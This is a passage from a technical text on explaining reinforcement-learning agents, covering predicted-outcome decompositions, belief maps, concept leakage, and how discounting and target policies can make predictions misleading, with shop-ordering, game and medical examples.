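The designer starts with a list of outcomes that people understand. For the shop these might be stock-outs, wasted units, units in storage and emergency deliveries. The agent learns a general value function for each. The target policy is the agent's own *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest action value. A second network, the combining function *C*, turns the *n* predictions for an action into its action value:

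$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_n(s,a)\big)$$

The combining function doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It can learn that a stock-out costs more in some circumstances than in others. It also learns the weights, so nobody has to know them in advance.

A badly chosen list of outcomes makes the explanations uninformative. If the list contained only the reward, its prediction would already be the action value. The agent could still learn well, but the manager would be told only that it ordered 30 units because it expected more reward. Lin and colleagues suggest listing both how an episode can end and what can happen along the way. For a continuous quantity such as speed, the designer can count the time spent in a meaningful range or add up the changes from step to step.

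### Two updates that depend on each other

The definition is circular. The predictions describe what will happen under the greedy policy, the greedy policy depends on the action values, and the combining function computes the action values from the predictions. When a different action becomes the best one, the predictions have to describe a different future, and the new predictions may change the best action again.

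Lin and colleagues deal with this as deep Q-networks do, by computing the learning targets from a second copy of the networks that changes more slowly. In the simplest version, the copy stays frozen for *K* learning steps and then takes on the current weights. The copy also picks the next action, *a′*, and both updates use it:

$$\text{target for } Q_i:\; C_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{target for } Q:\; r + \beta\, Q'(s',a')$$

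Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the cumulant of outcome *i*, *r* is the reward, and primes on *Q* mark the copy. The two discount factors, γ and β, may differ.

Suppose the agent orders 30 units, throws one away in the next period and receives a reward of 0.6. In the new state, the copy gives an order of 10 the highest action value, 7, and predicts a waste of 1.5 for it. With both discount factors at 0.9, the target for waste is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and the target for the action value is 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9. The waste prediction moves towards 2.35, while the combining function learns to turn the current predictions into a number closer to 6.9.

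The error in the action value changes only the combining function. The predictors learn only from their own errors, so the agent can't directly distort its waste prediction to earn more reward.

### When the learning converges

Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the agent learns the optimal policy. It keeps its predictions in a table, with an entry for every state and action. To find an action value, it assigns the predictions to one of a finite number of cells, for example by rounding them, and looks up the value stored for that cell. The theorem has three conditions:

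- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, with step sizes that shrink in the way ordinary Q-learning requires;
- a small enough change in the predictions never moves them to another cell;
- any two cases that share a cell after an update of the predictions must also have the same updated action value.

Lin and colleagues call the last condition *Bellman sufficiency*. In the shop, it rules out two orders having the same predicted outcomes but different long-run rewards. If all three conditions hold, then for some *K* the policy converges to the optimal one and the predictions get as close as desired to their true values under that policy. It is an open problem whether a similar result holds with *K* = 1.

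The proof works because the targets stay fixed while the copy is frozen. The predictions converge first. Each case then stays in the same cell, so the action values can converge too.

As written, though, the theorem covers almost no cases. At a rounding border, such as 0.5 between 0 and 1, the smallest change moves a prediction into another cell, so only a table with a single cell meets the second condition for every possible prediction. The proof also assumes that one fixed *K* is always long enough, but when outcomes are random, an unlucky run of any fixed length can leave the estimates far off. Both gaps look fixable by keeping predictions away from the borders and letting the intervals grow, but the printed proof does neither. It also doesn't cover neural networks, though ordinary deep Q-learning has no general guarantee for them either.

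### Turning the predictions into an explanation

If the combining function is a weighted sum, the manager can multiply each difference in predictions by its weight, as before, and there will be no remainder. Other combining functions have no fixed weights, because the effect of one more stock-out can depend on the other predictions.

Lin and colleagues therefore use *integrated gradients*, a method that other researchers had developed for scoring the inputs of a neural network. It starts from the predictions for the rejected action, *q<sub>b</sub>*, moves in a straight line to those for the chosen action, *q<sub>a</sub>*, and averages the slope of *C* along the way:

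$$\bar w_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial Q_i}\big(q_b + u\,(q_a - q_b)\big)\,du$$

The change in *C* along the line is the sum of the changes due to each prediction, so the average slopes serve as weights that account for the whole gap:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i \bar w_i\,\big[Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,b)\big]$$

Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if it satisfies this equation. (In practice they average over 30 points on the line, so the sum is very slightly off.)

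Suppose the shop's agent has learned the combining function

$$C = 10 - 5x - 0.4w - 0.15h - e - xw,$$

where *x* stands for stock-outs, *w* for wasted units, *h* for units in storage and *e* for emergency deliveries. The product *xw* makes stock-outs and waste more costly in combination, perhaps because customers who meet both go elsewhere.

| | Order 30 | Order 10 | Average slope | Contribution |
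|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-outs | 0.20 | 0.60 | −6.25 | +2.5 |
| Wasted units | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.80 | −1.2 |
| Units in storage | 3 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Emergency deliveries | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.00 | +0.3 |
| Action value | 7.25 | 5.95 | | +1.3 |

The slope for stock-outs is −5 − *w*. Between the two orders, *w* runs from 0.5 to 2.0 and averages 1.25, so the average slope is −6.25. Multiplying that by the difference in stock-outs, −0.40, gives the larger order an advantage of 2.5.

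Lin and colleagues then reduce the explanation to a minimal sufficient one, as in reward decomposition. In this example, "fewer stock-outs" is sufficient by itself because its advantage of 2.5 outweighs the total disadvantage of 1.5.

The total of 1.3 is a fact about the agent, but its division between stock-outs and waste is partly a convention. Changing the stock-outs first gives contributions of +2.2 from stock-outs and −0.9 from waste, while changing the waste first gives +2.8 and −1.5. Integrated gradients gives the midpoint for each. Soundness as defined is a weak requirement, since an explanation could also meet it by crediting the whole 1.3 to emergency deliveries, with an absurd weight. Integrated gradients takes its weights from real slopes of the combining function, but it measures those slopes partway between two actions. The combinations of predictions there may not match any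 order the agent could place, and may never have appeared in training.

### Three games

Lin and colleagues trained agents on two standard control problems and a strategy game, with 10 complete runs for each agent. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft and predicts eight outcomes, such as changes in velocity and tilt, engine use and a safe landing. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and its predictions include how long the cart and the pole will stay within safe ranges.

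The strategy game, Tug of War, runs inside StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers for a top lane or a bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One agent predicts 17 outcomes, and another predicts 131. Of the 17, twelve are the damage that each of three kinds of soldier will do to each of the four bases, four cover which base will be weakest at the end, and one is whether the game will reach its limit of 40 waves.

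One comparison agent was a plain deep Q-network. The other had the same layout as the ESP agent but was not trained on the named outcomes, so its middle layer could hold whatever helped it earn reward.

In the control problems, the final performance of all the agents was statistically indistinguishable. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the standard ones or better, and the agent with 17 outcomes consistently won nearly every game against the opponent it trained with. The agent with the same layout but no named outcomes never learned the game when its middle layer held 17 numbers. It did learn with 131, but more slowly than the ESP agent. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow middle layer. Training on the outcomes presumably helped the ESP agent learn useful values for that layer.

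Prediction errors were measured by comparing the predictions with averages from many simulations of the agent's policy, which started from a set of test states and covered every possible first action. The errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole they rose sharply before they fell, because early in training the agent failed within seconds, which made its future easy to predict. The test states came from the agent's own play, so situations it rarely encountered had little effect on the measured errors.

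The explanations mostly agreed with common sense. In one Tug of War position, the agent sent soldiers to the top lane, where it was short of defenders, instead of spending as much as possible on the bottom lane. It predicted that enemy soldiers called Immortals would do 80% damage to its top base after the rejected purchase and almost none after the chosen one, and this difference contributed most to the choice.

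### Two bad decisions

In Cart Pole, Lin and colleagues took a state in which the cart was near the right edge of the track and still moving right. The agent pushed left, mainly because of the edge. They then mirrored the state, so that the cart was heading for the left edge. The agent should now have pushed right, but it pushed left again. According to the explanation, it did so to keep the pole upright, and the left edge had little influence on its choice. They conclude that the agent had never learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there.

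Each contribution is a difference between predictions multiplied by a slope, so a small contribution can have two causes. The agent may have predicted that both pushes were about equally likely to take the cart off the track, or it may have predicted the danger correctly but given it too little weight. An engineer has to look at both the difference and the slope to know whether to repair the predictor or the combining function.

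The other bad decision lost a game of Tug of War. An opponent the agent had not trained against was attacking the bottom lane heavily. The agent had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, and could have defended its base, but it bought only one building for that lane and the base fell. The explanation compared this purchase with a larger one for the same lane. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would protect the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane, using soldiers it would buy with the money saved.

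Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent had never lost to an attack like this in training, and recommend more varied opponents. They didn't retrain either agent to see whether this fixed the mistakes, so the causes are still guesses. The explanations are more certain, because the agent computed its choice from these numbers. This makes them useful for debugging, since they accurately show an engineer the bad reasons behind a choice.

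An explanation can be faithful to the agent's choice even when the predictions it uses are impossible. The agent with 131 outcomes predicted negative numbers of surviving soldiers, but its explanations still added up. Lin and colleagues propose an output layer that cannot produce negative values.

### Belief maps

Saulières groups ESP models with the method of Yau and colleagues because both explain an action by the outcomes the agent expects. The two methods are faithful for different reasons. In an ESP model, the predictions produce the choice. In Yau and colleagues' method, an ordinary Q-learning agent makes the choice, and a second table, the *belief map*, is updated in step with its Q-values.

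The map for an action holds the agent's expected future visits to each state-action pair. Each entry is a general value function whose cumulant is 1 whenever the agent is in that state and takes that action. The map is similar to the *successor representation*, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines in almost the same way and traces to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan.

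Whenever the agent updates an action value *Q*, it also updates the map *H*, with the same step size α and the same next action *a′*:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a')\big]$$

The term **1**<sub>*s,a*</sub> is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. Yau and colleagues proved by induction that the visits in *H*, multiplied by their rewards, always add up to *Q*. At the start everything is zero, so the two sides match. If they match before an update, multiply the second line by the rewards. *H(s,a)* becomes *Q(s,a)*, **1**<sub>*s,a*</sub> becomes *r*, and *H(s′,a′)* becomes *Q(s′,a′)*, which turns the second line into the first. (This step needs a reward that is the same every time the agent takes that action in that state.)

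Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B, where it earns 2 and the episode ends. With a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the action value at A is 0.45 just after its second update, which happens in the second run. The map for A then contains 0.75 visits to A and 0.225 visits to B. Only B has a reward, so multiplying the map by the rewards gives 0.225 × 2 = 0.45, as the theorem requires.

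The same example shows how little the equation guarantees. The agent is in A, so the correct number of visits to A is 1, and the correct number for B is 0.9. The map is wrong about both. It must contain an error because it matches an action value that is also wrong and should be 1.8. The entry for A could be 40 without changing the sum, because A earns no reward. A map with 200 entries has to satisfy only one equation, which leaves 199 of them free.

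The updates do more than the equation does, because they give each past experience the same influence on the map as on the action value. The map therefore records where the action value came from, mistakes included, as Yau and colleagues intend. But this record is exact only for tables. In a neural network, an error for one state can affect others, and it may affect the map differently from the action values, so agreement between the two is a weak test of the map.

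A stronger test is possible. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correct map of future visits gives a policy's action values for any reward. A tester could therefore invent new rewards, run the policy in a simulator to see how much of each it collects, and compare the totals with the map's predictions. With a reward of 1 for visiting A and nothing for B, the map above gives 0.75, while the simulator would give 1. Each new reward adds another equation to check. However, this tests whether the map is right about the world, so an accurate map of an agent's false expectations should fail.

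The maps also take a lot of memory. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 action values, and each has its own map of 400 entries, so the maps hold 160,000 numbers in total.

### What action values alone cannot show

Yau and colleagues say that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcomes after training. They prove this with the two-route example, in which the action values are the same whichever route the agent expects to take.

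A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper in 2020, objected that this is a single counterexample and shows only that such explanations are not always possible. One counterexample is enough to rule out a fully general method, so the objection doesn't refute the theorem. But the theorem is narrower than it sounds, because people who want to explain an agent usually have more information than its action values.

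Anyone with a simulator can run the policy and see where it goes. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer questions about trained agents, does this because it requires no retraining. Another reviewer asked what a belief map adds to such a run. The map shows what the agent learned to expect, which can differ from what the simulator shows will happen, as with the blackjack player that overestimated its risk of going over 21. The conference's summary review of the paper by Yau and colleagues criticized it for not stating this assumed mismatch at the outset, and called for experiments to show that it occurs in the real world.

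People can also edit the state and see how the agent's estimate of its future reward changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states they tested, the estimate was higher with both a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in hand than with either alone or neither. The agent had evidently learned the rule, although it had trained only on reward. In 89.1% of comparisons, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes, presumably because most of the rewards would already be gone.

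So we can learn a good deal about an agent's expectations after training. But these edits compare one state with another. They wouldn't distinguish between two equally good routes from the same state, and the theorem of Yau and colleagues still holds despite them. The estimates also come from a network that is used to train the policy but not to choose actions afterwards.

Another reviewer asked for a kind of test that belief maps lack, in which someone uses information from a map to change the agent's behaviour. Deleting a belief map does not affect what the agent does, but an ESP agent could not choose an action without its predictions.

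### When a prediction carries more than its name

An ESP agent has to use the number labelled "waste", but it may not use it as a measure of waste. Suppose the predictor gives 2.00 on ordinary days and 2.03 before a public holiday, when the true figure is 2.00 in both cases. The combining function could learn to treat the extra 0.03 as a sign of the holiday. The explanation would then attribute a decision about holiday trade to waste.

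Researchers have studied this problem, which they call *leakage*, mostly in *concept bottleneck models*. These classifiers predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. Leakage occurs when a predicted concept contains information about the label that the true concept does not. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it classify someone as male. The paper warns that even accurately predicted concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model perform worse.

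Leakage also means that a predicted 0.8 can no longer be interpreted as an 80% probability that the concept is present, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out. Forcing each concept to be 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Predicted stock-outs and waste are continuous numbers, so their later decimal places can carry a lot of extra information.

ESP agents avoid one known cause of leakage, which is joint training. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that training the concepts and the main task together produced significant leakage, even in models whose designers had removed the correlations between concepts. Joint training lets errors in the final label change the concepts. In an ESP agent, errors in the action value never reach the predictors.

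The predictors can still make errors on their own. If they overestimate waste before holidays for any reason, the combining function can exploit that error. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in one type of model and attributed it to a final layer that picked up information about the label from continuous concept values. The paper used two tests. The first retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so that they carry no information. If the model still classifies well, it must be getting its information in some other way. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, and accuracy falls if the model depended on something else in the predictions.

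The second test would suit an ESP agent. A tester would replace each prediction with the average from many simulated runs and see whether the agent's choices got worse. Lin and colleagues simulated these averages to measure the prediction errors, but they didn't test for leakage. A drop in reward would suggest leakage but wouldn't prove it, because the combining function might have learned to correct for harmless errors in the predictions. Similarly, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a leaky classifier's concepts by hand can make its answers less accurate.

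A low leakage score doesn't necessarily show that a model's decisions depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the predicted concepts carried than the true ones, using a single training run for each of four types of model. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and the worst type scored 0.108. The best type scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts can't carry extra information into the decision.

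Evidence that an agent uses a concept does not show what the concept means. *Prism* (2026) added a concept bottleneck to an agent that plays the board game Go. When the researchers replaced the agent's concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions, its move changed in 69.4% of cases. One concept, which the paper calls C16, was active in 15.4% of positions, and replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random ones cut its win rate from 100% to 51.8%. A person would still have to find out what C16 stands for before reading it as a reason for a move.

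Accurate predictions can also mislead. The Tug of War agent with 131 outcomes correctly predicted that it would earn more money after a worse purchase, because the game would last longer and players receive money in every wave. A combining function could easily learn to treat predicted income as a measure of how long the game will last and count higher income *against* an action. This isn't leakage, since the true income contains the same information, but a reader who saw "higher income" listed as a disadvantage would still be puzzled.

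Little is known about how much reinforcement-learning agents leak. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, leaves open whether a more elaborate bottleneck would leak so much that it became obsolete.

### Are the named outcomes enough?

In the earlier worked example, a storage charge that the agent didn't predict showed up as a remainder of −0.3. An ESP agent has no remainder, so the effect of an omitted outcome has to be assigned to the outcomes it does predict. Suppose the designer leaves storage off the list. Orders that fill the storeroom also tend to produce waste, so the combining function will learn to charge more for waste. To account for the missing 0.3 in the example, it would have to charge another 0.2 for each of the 1.5 extra wasted units. The explanation would add up exactly,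 but it would attribute the storage charge to waste.

If no listed outcome can stand in for the missing one, the agent makes worse decisions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with an agent that sees only concepts of its current state. Four states form a ring, and the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbour. It earns 1 per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. An agent that sees only whether its state's number is even can stay in the odd states and leave the even ones, for an average return of 9.5. An agent that sees only whether the number is divisible by 3 can't distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4. It therefore leaves all three, although it would do better to stay in state 1, and its average return is 9.1. An explanation in terms of divisibility by 3 would accurately describe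 this agent's choices but wouldn't indicate which concept it lacked.

Raman and colleagues also give a bound on the loss. Let ε be the largest difference in action value between two states that the concepts don't distinguish. An agent that makes the best use of the concepts then loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 20, which is no help when rewards of at most 1 per step already limit every return to 10. The bound is more useful for choosing concepts than as a guarantee, and Raman and colleagues built a method that picks the set of concepts with the smallest ε from a list of candidates. Bellman sufficiency requires something similar of predictions, with ε equal to zero.

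Some gaps are easy to close once someone notices them. A prediction of average waste could not capture the disposal firm's flat fee, but adding "more than 10 units spoil at once" to the list of outcomes would fix this.

Giving an ESP agent's combining function the full state as an extra input would bring back the remainder, and the agent's choice would no longer have to follow from its predictions. A designer who can't find the missing outcome may still be tempted to add this input. Some concept models have a bypass of this kind, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing it can make them substantially less accurate.

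## Does the prediction describe the future the agent will bring about?

Even when a prediction is accurate and the agent uses it, a reader can draw a false conclusion by mistaking what it predicts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an example in which enemy heroes chased two of OpenAI Five's heroes away from a tower, and the two heroes' predictions of destroying it fell to zero. Half a minute later, minor soldiers that no player controls destroyed the tower. The predictions were correct because each concerned only whether that hero would help destroy the tower, but a viewer who read them as the tower's chance of falling would have thought it was safe.

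That mistake is about the cumulant, which is easy to look up. Displays rarely show a prediction's target policy, its discount factor or the action it is conditioned on, so mistakes about those are harder to catch.

### One shelf, two predictions

Suppose the chance that the milk runs out tonight is 0.1. From tomorrow, a cautious policy would order so much that the shelf never emptied again. The shop's own agent, which also has to limit waste, allows 0.3 stock-outs a day. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the predicted stock-outs are

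$$\text{cautious policy: } 0.1 \qquad\qquad \text{main policy: } 0.1 + 0.3\,(0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.1 + 0.3 \times 9 = 2.8.$$

Both numbers are exact, and both start from the same stock on the shelf and the same order tonight. A manager who thinks the 0.1 describes this agent will expect hardly any stock-outs but will get one about every third day.

When the target policy is the one that minimises the predicted quantity, such as stock-outs, an exact prediction may be too low for the main policy but never too high, because no policy can have fewer stock-outs than the minimising one. A high prediction therefore means many stock-outs whatever the agent does next, while a low one shows only that the agent *could* avoid them. Two low predictions side by side are even more misleading, because low predicted waste may assume that the agent stops ordering, while low predicted stock-outs may assume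 that it keeps the shelf full.

Subtracting the predictions for two orders removes the problem only if the orders make no difference after tonight. Say the chance of running out tonight is 0.1 after an order of 30 and 0.4 after an order of 10. If the shop is in the same position tomorrow either way, the difference is 0.3 under both policies. But if the smaller order leaves the shelf low and the main policy needs a day to catch up, causing 0.2 more stock-outs tomorrow, the true difference is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48. The cautious policy would refill the shelf in the morning, so its predictions still differ by 0.3.

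Changing one term of the learning update fixes this. Suppose no stock-out occurs tonight. Tomorrow the main policy will order 10, for which the current estimate is 0.6, while the minimising policy would order 40, for which the estimate is 0.05. If the update assumes the minimising policy, it moves tonight's prediction towards 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If it assumes the main policy, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Juozapaitis and colleagues update towards the main policy's action so that their predictions for all reward types describe the same future.

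A manager could also compare the two predictions. In the first example, the difference between 2.8 and 0.1 is the discounted number of stock-outs that the agent could avoid if that were its only goal. The manager can then ask whether the reduction in waste is worth the extra stock-outs.

### What the grocery predictions assume

Each prediction in Kalwar and colleagues' grocery study has a target policy of this minimising kind. It is reasonable to infer that the training updates also assume these policies, although the paper's main text includes neither the update rule for the predictions nor the discount factor. Kalwar and colleagues do state that the predictions and the action values are trained in the same deep Q-network framework, where the update uses the best next action according to the estimate being trained. When the goal is to keep a quantity low, the best action is the one with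 the lowest estimate. They also call the main policy's orders "off-policy data" for the predictions, meaning experience from a policy other than the target policy.

The heat maps are mixed evidence. Predicted stock-outs on the fullest shelves are about zero at every level of demand except the highest, for which the map has no cases. This would be odd for predictions about the main policy, unless the discount factor were low, because deliveries can't quite keep up with sales and even a full shelf should eventually run down and risk a stock-out. Values near zero would be expected under a policy that always refills the shelf. The impossibly high waste prediction of 2.7 shelves is evidence the other way, unless it is an error in a rarely visited state.

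If the inference is right, the stock-out map would give almost no information about how often the agent's own ordering will leave the shelf empty next week. A policy that fills the shelf at every opportunity hardly ever runs out after the first period, provided the delivery limits leave room for its orders, so nearly all of a predicted 0.56 would concern the quarter of a day after the order. The paper's abstract uses the term "stock-out probability", while the printed formula is a discounted sum, but the two are almost equal for this target policy.

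Engineers have good reasons to choose such policies. The exploring agent needs them to pick its exploratory orders. Rafiee and colleagues also found that predictions about greedy policies, which make the predicted signal as large as possible, tended to help a new agent most. Predictions about the main policy were often less useful, although they helped in two picture-based grid worlds when the signal was the change in an observation. Even pre-training on predictions about a random policy was usually better than no pre-training. Engineers who tune the predictions for learning speed therefore have little reason to make them about the main policy. If they also want explanations, they could add a second set of heads that make predictions about the main policy, behind a stop-gradient.

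Another advantage of predictions about a fixed or minimising policy is that they stay true when the main policy changes. After Kalwar and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for waste, the agent had to learn to order differently, but the smallest possible number of stock-outs from a given starting state of the shelf did not change. A prediction about the main policy would have needed retraining.

### A policy that exists only in training

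A prediction can also describe the agent as it behaved while it was learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues discuss an older method, based on the SARSA algorithm, whose update uses the next action the agent took, including random actions taken to explore. The deployed agent no longer explores, so the prediction is about a slightly different policy.

If one order in ten is random during training, and a random order empties the shelf one time in five, exploration adds 0.02 stock-outs to each later day. This adds 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to the prediction, even if the deployed agent never runs out. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that such values can produce counterintuitive explanations. Reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because a contrast also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those by trying them. On their small cliff grid, though, the parts learned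 this way ended up very close to the true values for the greedy policy.

### How to read a discounted sum

Nobody will mistake 2.8 for a probability. Sums below 1 are more dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prediction of 0.81 fits all of these futures:

- the milk will certainly run out on the third day and never again;
- there is an 81% chance that it runs out tonight, and none after that;
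- there is an 8.1% chance every day, for ever.

The manager would want a normal order in the first case and an emergency delivery in the second. In the third, perhaps nothing needs to change.

OpenAI Five's building predictions combine how likely a tower is to fall with how soon it will fall. With their two-minute horizon, a tower certain to fall in one minute scores about 0.61, and so does a tower with a 61% chance of falling immediately. The OpenAI paper warns against reading these numbers as calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event happens. The labels for the win prediction have no discount, so a 0.95 there can be read as roughly a 95% chance. The two kinds of prediction therefore use different scales, even when they appear on the same screen.

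People also commonly read the discount factor as a time window. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021) informally describes a general value function as predicting the total of a signal "over the next specified time window". For a discount factor of 0.9, people usually take the window to be 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps. This works when the signal is steady. In the example above, the expected number of stock-outs in ten days is 0.1 + 9 × 0.3, which is also 2.8. But it fails when the signal changes. If the shop runs out every day from day 11 to day 20 and on no other day, the ten-day total is 0 and the discounted sum is about 2.3.

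The definition in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* allows the discount factor to drop to 0 at the first stock-out. If it does, the future that scored 2.8 scores only 0.76, assuming that each day's risk is independent of the last. Both numbers are correct, but a manager who sees 0.76 can't tell that the shelf will keep running out.

A discounted sum also leaves out everything that has already happened. Naderi and colleagues plotted the estimated future reward of their Crafter agent over a whole game. The estimate started very high and dropped quickly, and it was close to zero by step 300, when the agent had already collected almost every achievement except the diamond. It stayed low until the agent found the diamond at step 610. Anyone who read the curve as a measure of how well the game was going would have thought the agent was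 doing badly when it was doing well. In the shop, predicted waste can fall on the day the milk goes sour, because that waste is no longer in the future.

The separate probability for each future step that Ruggeri and colleagues compute avoids most of these misreadings. It still depends on the target policy.

### When the prediction and the reward look ahead differently

An agent may discount its reward at one rate and its predictions at another. Rafiee and colleagues, for example, used six discount factors from 0 to 0.99 for predictions in two control problems where the main reward was undiscounted. This mismatch was harmless because they wanted only to improve learning, but in an explanation it can reverse the apparent reason for a choice.

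Suppose ordering 30 units leads to 8 spoiled units on day 10, and ordering 10 leads to a 0.3 chance of a stock-out on day 1. As before, a stock-out costs 5 and a spoiled unit costs 0.4.

| | Order 30 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | 8 units spoil on day 10 | 0.3 chance of a stock-out on day 1 |
| Cost in the action value (γ = 0.95) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Cost according to the predictions (γ = 0.5) | 0.006 | 1.5 |

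The agent orders 10 because of waste, but the display shows almost no waste. According to the predictions, the agent's order is worse than the alternative by 1.5. The remainder is about 2.0, four times the gap in action value, so the manager would look for an outcome missing from the list, even though the actual reason, waste, is already on it.

A prediction with a longer horizon than the agent's action values misleads in the opposite way. The display might show a lot of waste next month, and the manager would think the agent had weighed and accepted it, even though the agent's action values give almost no weight to anything that far ahead.

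OpenAI Five went through both situations. Its engineers measured how far ahead a discount looks as

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where *T* is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. The horizon of the building predictions was 120 seconds. The horizon of the main reward grew from 60 seconds to 840 over the course of training. At the start, therefore, the predictions looked further ahead than the reward. By the end, an event five minutes away had a weight of 0.70 in the reward and 0.08 in the building predictions. The agent could have been moving its heroes for the sake of a tower that its predictions barely registered.

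These distant rewards seem to matter for how the agent plays. When the engineers continued training an agent with horizons longer than its original 180 seconds, it won more often, and the gains continued up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The 30 to 90 seconds by which the building predictions anticipated attacks should therefore not be taken as the limit of the agent's planning. Even an attack certain to bring down a tower in four minutes would have scored only about 0.14 in those predictions.

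### A low risk that depends on the treatment

Now suppose the policy and the discount factor are the right ones. The shop's agent has learned predictions about its own main policy, and it predicts 0.2 stock-outs for one product. A supervisor who has been told to cut spending looks for products with a low risk of running out and cancels tonight's order for this one. The prediction was low because the agent was about to place that order, and without it the product runs out by morning.

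The best-known example comes from medicine, where researchers noticed the danger in time. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

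The model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia was true of the patients in the records. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and as a result they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. The model had learned the risk of death under the doctors' existing policy, but the hospitals were going to use it to change that policy. They would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low.

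The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of data, their AUC (the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

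Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was more accurate than logistic regression. They found the asthma pattern again, and also found lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The earlier project had missed these two patterns, which they suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

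Better accuracy would not have helped here. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer and needs repair only before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen if doctors carry on as they do now, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what will happen without admission. Asthmatics do have a lower risk, but "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively", according to a summary of an earlier talk in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Similarly, the shop's accountant can use the predicted 0.2 to budget for lost sales, but the supervisor can't use it to decide whether to cancel the order.

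### Predictions that change what they predict

Checking the predictions again after people have started to act on them may not catch such mistakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that predictions can pass this check while patients are being harmed.

In their main example, which is hypothetical but medically realistic, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those predicted to live longest, based on how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

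Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours used to survive for six months. Radiotherapy made no difference to the first group's survival, but without it only 30% of the second group survive, so the rates after the change are 70% and 30%. More patients die, yet the model separates the two groups better than before, and a hospital monitoring its accuracy would see an improvement.

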